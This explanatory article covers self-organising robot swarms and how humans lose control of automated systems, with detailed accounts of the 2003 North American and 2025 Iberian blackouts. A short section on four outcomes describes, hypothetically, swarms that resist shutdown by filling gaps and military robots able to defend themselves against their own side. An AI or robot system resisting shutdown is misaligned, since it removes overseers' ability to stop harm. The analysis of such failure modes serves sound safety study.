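# Self-organising robot groups that escape human control: how they fail and why the consequences are hard to predict

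## What it means for a group of robots to organise itself and escape control

A self-organising robot group is a set of machines whose joint behaviour arises from how each machine reacts to its neighbours and surroundings, without a central plan. Engineers build such groups because they can keep working after losing members, grow without a redesign, and operate where no single controller could see enough or send orders quickly enough. They are also harder to control because nobody specifies the group's behaviour directly, so the people responsible may not foresee harmful behaviour or know which part of the program to change when it occurs. Writers on robot ethics have raised this worry since at least 2006, and some have compared autonomous machines with electricity grids, where automatic equipment can spread a fault faster than operators can react.

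### Robots, swarms, fleets and agents

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically without a person directing each action. Autonomy comes in degrees. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, counts a remotely piloted Predator drone as a robot to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as navigation. It excludes a child's remote-controlled car because the operator makes all the decisions. The report's definition leaves aside consciousness and free will, which the control problem does not depend on.

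A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate through local sensing and messages, with no central controller. A robot fleet is a group of robots that one operator runs on the same software, such as a company's driverless taxis. The robots in a fleet don't have to coordinate with one another. An AI agent is a software system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps. It has no body, so it is not a robot, but agents can also work in groups.

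Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among a group's members, without a central plan. Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that is not written into any single member's program. Swarm designers want emergent behaviour, so they cannot simply remove it as a fault, as engineers in most other fields would.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a swarm. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) compared published definitions and found that a common one, a set of agents cooperating on a group task, would include a basketball team and might exclude a flock of starlings. They propose six conditions: several members, similar members, a group pattern that an observer can recognise, members that sense and act for themselves, local interaction, and no leader or outside control. Many other researchers accept swarms with dissimilar members. Starlings in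 flight meet all six conditions. Vega and Nowzari exclude a light show in which 400 drones form the shape of a bird, because the drones lack agency and their control is not decentralised. They also exclude the more than 75,000 rubber ducks that drift down the river in a yearly Chicago race, although the ducks look very much like a flock.

Ducks drifting on a river look coordinated because the same current pushes them all. A fleet of a hundred vehicles running the same software can look coordinated for a similar reason, because they all meet the same condition and respond in the same way at the same moment. This can be dangerous, but it is not self-organisation because the vehicles do not interact.

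### A circle that nobody programmed

Vega and Nowzari give an example of self-organisation simple enough to state in full. Each robot drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. It carries one sensor, which returns 1 if any other robot is inside a cone in front of it and 0 if not. The whole program is a rule for the turning rate $u$:

$$u = +\omega_{\max} \text{ if the sensor returns 1}, \qquad u = -\omega_{\max} \text{ if it returns 0}.$$

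Each robot turns hard one way if it sees another robot, and hard the other way if it does not. Under the right conditions, robots that follow this rule settle into a ring and travel round a common centre, a pattern known as milling. The rule does not specify a circle, a centre or a radius. The ring forms only because the robots respond to one another; a robot on its own would never see a neighbour, so it would always turn the same way and drive in a small loop.

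An observer can still measure the pattern. Vega and Nowzari take the distance from the group's centre to its farthest member, subtract the distance to its nearest member, and divide by the distance to the nearest member. The result is zero for a perfect circle, and the group is milling if its average speed is also above zero. In one of their simulations, which started from random positions, milling took about 100 seconds to appear, so someone who watched only the first minute would have reported disorder.

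The same ring can form in other ways. The six "robots" might be fixed points on one turning wheel, separate objects on set paths, or robots running a controller designed to hold a circle around a target. Because all of these can produce identical motion, Vega and Nowzari argue that motion alone cannot settle whether a group is a swarm. They also call the concepts subjective, because the judgement depends on what the observer knows about the inner workings. Other researchers disagree and hold that whether a pattern emerges does not depend on the observer.

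For control, the example matters more than the dispute. An engineer who wants to get rid of the ring has to know which mechanism produces it. If the robots follow set paths, the engineer can edit those paths, but the one-sensor rule contains no instruction about circles to edit.

### Foreseeing, correcting and stopping

Human control over a robot group means being able to predict what the group will do, correct it when it does something else, and stop it. People can lose one of these abilities without losing the others.

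People usually lose the ability to predict the group's behaviour first. The ring follows from the rule, but few people would foresee it from reading the rule, so the practical method is to run a simulation and watch. A simulation covers only the numbers of robots, the speeds and the surroundings that somebody thought to include. Lin and colleagues add two difficulties that arise even inside a single robot. First, teams write programs of millions of lines that no one member knows in full, and parts may interact in ways nobody tested. Second, robots that learn are even harder to predict, because if engineers knew what a robot would learn, they could program it in directly.

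Lin and colleagues concede that it is difficult, if not impossible, to certify any robot as free of error, but they think long, realistic, staged testing before deployment would relieve most of the main concerns. This seems right, though more so for single robots than for groups. A test of one robot running the circle rule would show it looping by itself, but not the ring that a group forms. The test has to include the group, at about the size and density at which people will use it.

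Correction means changing the group's behaviour while it keeps working. In a fleet, the operator can send new software or orders to every vehicle, provided the link holds. In a swarm, the operator can change the rule that each member follows, but the new rule's effect on the group is no easier to predict than the old one's. Alternatively, the operator can steer the swarm from outside, as a sheepdog steers a herd without instructing each sheep. Vega and Nowzari favour this mixture of outside guidance and simple reactions by individual members, and say they have not yet seen engineers build a comparable system.

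A fleet may be easy to stop, since one operator already has a link to every vehicle. A swarm has no central controller to switch off, so its designers have to add a channel that reaches every robot and keep it working when the robots scatter. Switching off only some of them may achieve little. Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a survey of ethical problems for the European Robotics Research Network, lists it as a benefit of self-organising teams that a group can perform even after losing most of its parts, but this makes it harder to end a bad behaviour. Lin and colleagues point out that a switch that automatically shuts off a military robot is also a weakness for an enemy to exploit. Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, since a drone that stops its rotors falls on whatever is below.

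### Four outcomes, and which of them are loss of control

Much of the confusion about robots "escaping control" comes from using one phrase for quite different events. There are four outcomes to keep apart.

1. The group stops working. The robots halt, scatter or fail to finish the task.
2. The group does the wrong thing, and people can stop it before it does serious harm.
3. The group does the wrong thing, and people cannot stop it in time.
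4. The group acts against attempts to stop it.

Loss of control is a state in which the responsible people cannot correct or stop a system in time to prevent harm. The third outcome therefore counts, but the second does not, however strange the behaviour. The first normally does not count either, because a halted group is only an expensive nuisance. It does count when the halt itself causes harm and nobody can correct it soon enough, as when stationary vehicles block the road that an ambulance needs.

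Much of the definition depends on the words "in time". People lose control when a fault does damage before they can notice it, decide what to do and make the decision take effect. The same error in the same robots can therefore fall under the second outcome in an empty warehouse and under the third beside a runway. People can also lose control of a single machine, without any self-organisation. Lin and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army that malfunctioned in October 2007 and was not stopped in time, killing nine friendly soldiers and wounding 14.

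In the fourth outcome, the one most common in fiction, the group resists being shut down. This counts as loss of control if the resistance lasts long enough for harm to follow. If the group is shut down before then, its resistance is still a serious warning. A group can resist without any wish to survive. If designers program a swarm to fill the gap whenever a member drops out, an operator who switches robots off one at a time will find others moving into their places, because the program treats a deliberate shutdown like any other fault. Designers might also build in resistance on purpose. Lin and colleagues discuss whether military robots, which cost from $100,000 to millions of dollars, should be able to defend themselves against destruction, capture and hacking. A robot with that ability could use it against its own side's technicians if it misidentified them.

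### Where the worry was first written down

The early statements were written when there were few real cases to cite. Veruggio's *Roadmap* remarks that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with dramatic situations. It grew out of a workshop in Genoa in early 2006 and draws on contributions from more than 50 scientists and technologists. It uses the term "robot ecology" for large teams of dissimilar robots that divide tasks among themselves where distance, signal delay or a lack of local information makes central control impossible. The problems it lists for networked robots and such teams include unpredictable team behaviour, unclear liability, hacking, and the dependability of primary services that rely on complex systems.

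These are single lines in a list, with no supporting argument or example. The only recommendation is to update fault-tolerance standards to allow for "cross-effect complexity", which presumably means faults that arise between machines. The *Roadmap* goes further in its chapter on humanoid robots, recommending that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy when correct behaviour is not guaranteed. Veruggio does not repeat this recommendation for robot teams. It would be hardest to meet there, because the team organises itself to do a job that a central controller cannot.

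Alan Winfield and colleagues, who build robot swarms, have also warned that a swarm might be hard to control once it misbehaves. Their work includes Winfield and Nembrini's failure analysis of a laboratory swarm.

The comparison with power grids has a narrower origin than its later use might suggest. The *Roadmap*'s chapter on networked robots does not make this comparison. It uses the word "GRID" to refer to grid computing, the pooling of many computers over a network.

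Lin and colleagues do make the comparison, but not in their list of six technical challenges. The entry closest to robot groups is about coordinated attacks. In it, they note that robots can easily network with one another, that a team of them may need its own chain of command, and that a more complex system creates more opportunities for error. Another entry, on robots running amok, covers malfunction, hacking and the kill switch, but neither entry mentions electricity.

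Earlier in their report, in a survey of the pressures behind military robotics, they describe two grid blackouts as examples of failures in civilian computer systems. In Florida in early 2008, utility computers automatically shut off and rerouted power after a small fire at one substation. In the north-east of North America in the summer of 2003, by their account, a single fallen tree set off a chain of computer-initiated outages that left practically no time for anyone to intervene. These cases lead them to worry that people may be unable to halt a chain of events started by autonomous military systems, such as high-speed unmanned aircraft, if those systems act at speeds beyond human comprehension.

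The original comparison is about speed. Automatic equipment once acted too fast for its operators, and armed machines might do the same. This would apply equally to a single fast aircraft. Lin and colleagues discuss emergent behaviour a page later, but they mean behaviour that arises from the sheer complexity of a system, and they do not connect it to the blackouts or to robots that react to one another. They also do not claim that a self-organising robot group would fail in the way a grid fails.

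## The North American blackout of August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity. This is one of the two blackouts behind Lin and colleagues' worry about automatic actions that leave people no time to intervene. The failure spread through simple protective devices, not robots, and each device reacted to measurements at its own line or generator. The fullest account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), differs from Lin and colleagues' summary in finding that people had about an hour to intervene, but that the operators in charge did not know they needed to.

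### How a grid shares its load

A power grid connects generators to customers through a network of transmission lines. Electricity is too expensive to store in large quantities, so generators have to produce it as customers use it. Operators also cannot direct it down a chosen line without equipment that is too expensive for general use. Current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, a measure of how strongly each path opposes the flow. When one line drops out, its share of the current moves to the others immediately and automatically.

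In an invented example, a city draws its power through three identical lines, each of which disconnects if it carries more than 100 units. When the city uses 180 units, each line carries 60. If one line fails, the other two carry 90 each and stay connected. When the city uses 210 units, each line carries 70, and the loss of one puts 105 on each of the other two. Both then disconnect, and the city loses power even though only one line was faulty.

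In general, if $n$ identical lines each carry $x$ units, the loss of one leaves each survivor carrying

$$x' = \frac{n}{n-1}\,x.$$

With three lines and a limit of 100, the dividing point is therefore 66⅔ units per line. An operator who checked the lines one at a time would not notice that the grid had passed this point, because a line carrying 70 units is well inside its own limit. If one line then failed, the operator could still prevent a blackout by cutting off customers using 10 of the 210 units, which engineers call load shedding. If this happened before the two remaining lines disconnected, each would be back at 100.

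North American operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the grid always be able to withstand the loss of its most important single line or generator. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand the next one. The city with 60 units per line meets the criterion at first, but not after it loses a line, because a second loss would put all 180 units on the last line. Its operators would have to reduce the total flow to 100 units by cutting demand or starting generators inside the city.

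### What a protective relay does

A protective relay automatically disconnects grid equipment, such as a line or generator, when a measured value passes a limit. Engineers then say that the equipment has "tripped". The relay is meant to isolate a fault, such as a short circuit, before it causes damage, and can do this in less than a tenth of a second.

The most common type of relay on transmission lines measures voltage $V$ and current $I$ and calculates the apparent impedance, $Z = V/I$. In a short circuit the voltage drops and the current rises, so $Z$ becomes small. Each relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and acts without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond it, and acts after a slight delay. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment closer to the fault does not.

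$Z$ can also become small without a short circuit, because an overloaded line has a high current and a strained grid has a low voltage. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current rises by 50%, $Z$ falls by 40%. Zone 3 is the most likely to act in error because it has to act at a higher impedance than the other two zones to cover distant faults.

### An hour without alarms

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, lost a large generator near Cleveland at 13:31 and had to import more power. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its control room stalled. Operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch every reading on a large grid at once. The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate data and sending them to neighbouring organisations, but it had no way to warn the operators that the alarm software had failed. Because they saw no new alarms, the operators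 assumed that the grid was running normally.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. The system moved all its programs to a backup server, as designed, including the stalled alarm program, and 13 minutes later the backup failed. The two server failures were a small example of common-mode failure, in which several units fail together because they share a design, a supplier or a trigger. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic messages about both servers. They restarted the main one at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it. They did not tell the control room, and the alarms stayed frozen.

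Over the next hour FirstEnergy lost four of its 345,000-volt lines, the main routes for power into the Cleveland area.

| Line | Time of final trip | Load as share of emergency rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93% | Contact with a tree |
| Sammis–Star | 16:05:57 | about 120% | Relay action, with no fault on the line |

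The task force attributed the first three line failures to trees that had grown into space the company should have kept clear. Popular accounts of the blackout often begin with heavily loaded lines heating up, stretching and sagging, and the task force accepted that sagging may have contributed. But the Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree while carrying less than half its rated load. The lines touched several standing trees, not the single fallen tree that Lin and colleagues describe.

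After the Harding–Chamberlin line went out of service, FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. Like the invented city at 70 units per line, it had no line over its limit but could not safely lose another one. Under the rules, the company had 30 minutes to correct this, but its operators did not know the line was out.

Several people tried to warn FirstEnergy's operators. The Star–South Canton line had already tripped and reconnected once, at 14:27, and American Electric Power, the utility at the other end, telephoned at 14:32 and again at 15:19 to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. American Electric Power then dismissed its own recording of the event as a fluke, although it was correct. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant on Lake Erie called repeatedly about voltage spikes, and at 15:46 he warned, "We ain't going to be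 here much longer". A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper contact but reported the wrong line, which FirstEnergy's screens correctly showed to be working.

From 12:15 to 16:04, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the regional body meant to oversee FirstEnergy, effectively could not use its software for estimating the state of the whole network and testing what would happen after the next failure. This was partly because an analyst had switched off the software's automatic schedule to fix a problem and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

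From 15:39 the smaller 138,000-volt lines began to fail as they took on the power that the larger lines had been carrying. Overload caused most of these failures, as hot lines sagged until they touched something. FirstEnergy's staff began to understand the situation at about 15:45, but they never declared an emergency. The task force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of the company's total load, before 16:05:57 could have averted the wider blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

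### Seven minutes of automatic disconnection

Sammis–Star was the first of the large lines to trip without a fault. Voltage at the Star substation had fallen to about 91% of normal, and the current was at 120% of the line's rating. The apparent impedance, which is voltage divided by current, was therefore about a quarter lower than at normal voltage and full rated load. This was low enough for a zone 3 relay to respond as it would to a distant short circuit.

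The task force treats this as the moment when the trouble in Ohio turned into a cascade, a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely. For the first three minutes, the grid settled after each loss. At 16:08:59 and 16:09:06 two more large lines in Ohio tripped, and power flows began to swing between New York, Ontario and Michigan. Between 16:10:36 and 16:10:39 a series of lines across Michigan tripped, followed by the last large line from northern Ohio east into Pennsylvania.

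Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit still needed power, and the only remaining route ran the long way round Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. Within about a second, the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700. By 16:10:40 it had reversed to 2,100 megawatts from Michigan into Ontario. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as they would to a fault and disconnected the lines.

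By about 16:10:46 the north-eastern United States and eastern Ontario had become an electrical island. The area had been importing power before the cascade, so it now had too little generation for its demand, and frequency and voltage became unstable. Relays disconnect generators under such conditions to prevent damage, and each disconnection on the island made the shortage worse for the generators still running. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down.

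The blackout stopped spreading partly because the same disconnections had cut the unstable area off from its neighbours. Dense networks of very high-voltage lines to the south and west also absorbed the swings without tripping. Most of New England kept its power because it had enough generation and fast automatic load shedding to bring supply and demand back into balance.

### Whether the relays failed

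Fourteen important lines, including Sammis–Star, tripped in under five minutes on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave like them. The task force found that all of these relays "operated according to their settings", so repairing any of them or replacing it with an identical one would have changed nothing. Each time a relay disconnected an overloaded line, more power flowed onto the lines that remained.

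Ordinary faults also contributed. Trees short-circuited lines, the alarm software stalled, and at 15:59 a circuit breaker failed at the West Akron substation, disconnecting five more lines. Such faults were the main cause of the collapse until 16:05:57, after which it spread mostly through devices working as designed.

The protective devices that operated correctly were following settings that engineers had chosen to protect particular lines and generators. The engineers had not coordinated those settings to contain a cascade, and had not intended to. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on their larger lines because the relays could trip on overload. In eastern Canada, the power surge set off a scheme designed to respond to the loss of a line between the Maritime provinces and New England. The scheme shut down 380 megawatts of generation while that line was still working.

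The task force concluded that the relays greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, but not that they caused it. Without them, overloaded lines might have stayed in service until they sagged into something. One smaller line in Ohio lasted about 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating. The investigators thought a delay of 15 minutes to an hour might have let people recognise the problem and shed load. This is plausible but far from certain, given how many warnings FirstEnergy had already missed. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage looks more promising because it would not have depended on anyone in the control room noticing the problem, which makes the blackout a poor argument against automation in general.

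The blackout also complicates Lin and colleagues' point about speed. After the Sammis–Star line tripped, the machinery did act too fast for anyone to stop it. But FirstEnergy's operators had effectively lost control before then, slowly enough for several telephone calls, because they did not know there was a problem to correct.

### What the task force blamed, and which rules changed

The task force defined causes in terms of the organisations whose duty it was to foresee and deal with what could go wrong, and it sorted them into four groups:

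- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland–Akron area was to voltage problems, and the company ran its grid with unsuitable voltage limits.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that their system was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy did not control the trees under its lines.
- The bodies overseeing the interconnected grid did not provide effective diagnostic help as events unfolded.

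Weaknesses in training and organisation contributed to these problems. FirstEnergy's operators had learned mainly on the job, with no simulator practice for emergencies. The company did not routinely test how the next failure would affect its grid. MISO lacked both a clear view of FirstEnergy's grid and the signed agreement that would have given it full authority over the company.

The industry as a whole was partly to blame. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal practice, and the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, had no standard for tree clearance. NERC identified seven violations of the standards it did have, but it could not enforce those standards and relied on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. NERC's own report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, found many of the same factors in the blackouts of 1965 and July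 1996, including power lines touching trees, operators who could not see what was happening, and poor emergency training.

The task force's top recommendation, out of 46, was that Congress make compliance with reliability standards mandatory and enforceable, which it did. *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*, by Bhatt and Myrda, reports that NERC took on the new role of Electric Reliability Organization in July 2006 and that mandatory compliance began in June 2007. According to *Power Blackout*, a chronology by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the commission had already ordered FirstEnergy in December 2003 to pay for an independent study of Ohio's grid.

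### The harm

The task force estimated that the blackout affected 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The number of deaths is less certain. A commonly quoted total is almost 100, but the statistical evidence concerns New York City. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes, cites research by Anderson and Bell that found a 25% rise in non-accidental deaths in the city and a higher risk of death for the rest of the month. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* gives the same figure for 2003 and a rise of about 122% in accidental deaths. These figures estimate how far deaths exceeded the expected number, so they do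 not identify which people died because of the blackout.

It is clearer how the blackout endangered people. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* describes failed refrigeration, stranded residents and water pumps that stopped working in buildings of more than six floors, and links the outage to more hospital admissions for respiratory illness. Rescuers freed people from lifts 800 times, according to *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of Tokyo that uses the 2003 blackout for comparison. Evening temperatures were moderate, so earlier researchers did not consider them a main reason for the deaths.

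## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electric power. The grid's voltage had risen too high, and protection systems disconnected generators, which drove the voltage higher still. The 2003 cascade had instead spread through overloaded lines on a grid whose voltage was too low.

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published a 472-page final report in March 2026. In its press slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (ENTSO-E, 2026), the panel described the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

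### Why voltage has to stay within a band

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a grid. Motors overheat and equipment stops working if it is too low. High voltage can break down insulation and burn out electronics, so generators have relays that disconnect them when voltage passes a limit.

Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth between the generators and the electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines without doing any work for customers. This flow is reactive power, measured in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Supplying more of it at one point in the grid raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

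A long transmission line does both. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, set out the balance, which for a single line is roughly

$$Q_{\text{absorbed}} = X I^2 - B V^2,$$

where $I$ is the current, $V$ is the voltage, and $X$ and $B$ are fixed properties of the line. When little current flows, the second term is the larger one, so a lightly loaded line supplies reactive power and pushes the voltage up. This often happens on sunny days, when rooftop panels serve nearby customers and less power has to travel over the main lines.

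To bring the voltage down, operators can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Generators can also absorb it, and can adjust the amount continuously if their controls respond to voltage. Large wind and solar plants in Spain instead ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in constant proportion to the useful power they produced. At a power factor of 0.98 the ratio is about 0.2, so a plant that cuts its output by 500 megawatts (MW) also absorbs about 100 MVAr less reactive power, even if the voltage is already too high.

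Spain's voltage rules also left little margin for error. Its main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Most of Europe keeps such lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The grid could therefore be within its own limit and almost at the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect.

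### Half an hour of oscillations

The weather that day was mild and sunny, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Voltage had been more variable than usual since about 9:00. Between 12:03 and 12:08, power and voltage on the peninsula swung about 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this to the power electronics of generating equipment in southern Spain. A slower swing followed from 12:19 to 12:22, of a well-known type in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other about once every five seconds.

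Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure of cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain, and the oscillations died down. But both measures raised the voltage, because cutting exports reduced the current on the lines and each reconnected line supplied reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use.

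Voltage was still below 420 kV at that point, and the oscillations had not breached any of the criteria that European operators use to classify incidents. By damping the oscillations, the operators had moved the grid closer to excessive voltage, for which they had no comparable procedure or warning. pv magazine reports that they could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

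### From the first disconnection to the collapse

From 12:32:00 the voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants reduced their output, so they absorbed less reactive power. The panel reconstructed what followed almost second by second.

| Time | Seconds from the Granada trip | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | −57 to −9 | Large renewable plants reduce output | about 500 MW |
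| Same period | | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | 20 to 21 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
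| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects | |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and they stopped doing so when they disconnected. The voltage on the 400 kV grid there was 417.9 kV just before the trip, which is acceptable even by the stricter European standard. Overvoltage relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the lower-voltage side of its transformer, where it can be too high while the main line is still within limits. Someone watching only the main line would have had no reason to expect the trip.

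An invented example shows why one disconnection can lead to the next. Three plants in one area are set to disconnect when the voltage reaches 418, 421 and 424 kV, and every 100 MVAr of lost absorption raises the area's voltage by 3 kV. Each plant absorbs 150 MVAr, so losing one adds 4.5 kV. If the voltage reaches 418 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 422.5 kV. The second plant then disconnects, which raises the voltage to 427 kV and disconnects the third. If each plant absorbed only 50 MVAr, the first loss would raise the voltage to 419.5 kV and the sequence would end there. It would also end there if another device absorbed an extra 100 MVAr before the second plant's relay acted.

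A cascade like this continues as long as each disconnection raises the voltage by more than the next plant's remaining margin. The panel found that this margin was too small at many plants. Some relays were set to disconnect below the voltage that the rules required the plants to withstand, and some disconnected instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

The three groups of trips removed about 2,000 MW, or about 2,500 MW with the earlier reductions by large plants. Early news coverage gave a much larger figure of about 15,000 MW within five seconds, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) put at 60% of Spanish demand. That figure presumably includes the general collapse that followed. Voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for only 16 seconds. This was too short to count as a voltage violation under the European classification, which requires more than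 30 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

### Why automatic load shedding did not help

Automatic load shedding protects a grid that has too little generation. When generators drop out, the remaining ones slow down under the extra load, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal level, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe. Relays detect the fall and cut off blocks of customers in stages until supply and demand balance again. Load shedding had kept most of New England supplied in 2003.

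In Spain and Portugal the relays worked as designed, cutting off customers and the pumps of hydroelectric storage plants. But they respond to frequency, which began to fall only at about 12:33:19, after the voltage cascade had removed the generation. Cutting demand also reduced the load on the lines, and Albustami and Taha list these disconnections among the causes of the voltage rise in the final minute. Where the relays cut off a district with many rooftop solar panels, they also removed the power those panels were generating.

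More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel found in simulations that the peninsula would have fallen out of step with Europe even with much higher inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change in speed. Solar panels provide no inertia by themselves, and a shortage of it in Spain was a common explanation after the blackout.

### Seconds for the machines, minutes for people

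After the Granada trip, an operator would have had 22 seconds to notice the voltage rise, understand that it was spreading, choose a reactor and connect it before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid. The panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the voltage, such as generators with suitable controls or a static synchronous compensator, an electronic device that responds within a few tenths of a second.

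The investigators of the 2003 blackout thought operators might have needed 15 minutes to an hour to recognise the problem and shed load. Fifteen minutes is about 40 times as long as the Spanish operators had. Connecting a reactor is simpler than diagnosing a failing grid, but it would have been too slow even if it took only a minute.

People had time to act before the cascade began. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, reports that Spain had persistent overvoltage before the blackout, with voltage repeatedly exceeding limits and generators and customers frequently disconnected. It also notes that Spain made little use of automatic switching for its reactors. The collapse itself can fairly be called the "first of its kind", but the weakness behind it had been visible for some time. Once the cascade began, even skilled control-room operators could not have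 made up for the missing automatic control.

### The dispute over responsibility

The panel declined to assign liability and left this to the national authorities. El Ideal Gallego's *Expertos europeos ratifican que el apagón fue causado por múltiples factores* (2026) reported that Klaus Kaschnitz, the Austrian engineer who co-led the panel, told reporters that there was no single culprit and that finding one had not been the panel's task. The panel included people from the Spanish grid operator and regulator, so it was not wholly independent of the parties, but its two leaders came from unaffected grid operators.

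The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed certain generators for failing to provide the voltage control that the rules required. It said its own reactors had worked correctly and were never meant to replace that control. The large power companies blamed Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, president of their association, Aelec, argued that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, meaning power from large spinning machines, and had not acted on repeated warnings about voltage. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) shows that Aelec still held this view three months after the final report.

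The panel's findings partly support each side. Several large conventional generators met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, below the required level, though the panel noted that some might have had exemptions. They faced no financial penalty, and the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond. But Red Eléctrica relied on manual switching and lacked adequate monitoring. Aelec's argument is stronger on voltage control than on inertia. Even so, extra conventional plants would have helped only if they absorbed reactive power when needed, and several of those already running had not done so reliably.

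The Spanish government's own committee also found many causes, including inadequate control of reactive power, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*. The government was an interested party too. Infobae's *Europa revela las causas del apagón* (2026) points out that the findings reflect on the energy ministry and the regulator, the CNMC, because national rules permitted the unusually wide voltage range. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants were not helping to control voltage, and was waiting for regulatory approval to change the requirement.

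### Whether renewable generation was to blame

The blackout became part of a political argument over Spain's reliance on wind and solar power and its planned closure of nuclear plants. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* reported that the government denied renewables had exposed the grid to collapse. Damián Cortinas, the president of ENTSO-E, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Fresco (2026) went further in *Un año después del apagón, sí sabemos sus causas*, arguing that renewables were never the cause, though he runs an energy industry association.

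The collapse began when three groups of wind and solar plants tripped, and the plants' fixed power factor made the voltage rise worse. This was due to rules and settings, since such plants can control voltage if required to. Albustami and Taha take a middle position, which fits the evidence better than either blaming renewable generation or clearing it entirely. They do not regard it as the direct cause, but they expect lightly loaded lines, fast changes in output and poor visibility of small generators to make high voltage with little safety margin more common.

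Some of the sequence is still unexplained. The panel could not establish why all of the 208 MW of small wind and solar generation was lost in the first minute. It also lacked enough data on relay settings to say exactly where and to what extent plants disconnected too early. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distributors and generating companies. Hardly anyone monitored rooftop systems, so the panel had to rely on records from two manufacturers for those.

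### The harm, and what has changed since

More than 50 million people lost power. Trains, traffic lights, cash machines, telephones and internet access failed across the peninsula. At least seven people in Spain and one in Portugal may have died as a result, from causes such as candle fires and generator fumes. Such counts can miss indirect deaths like those that statistical studies of the 2003 New York blackout tried to estimate.

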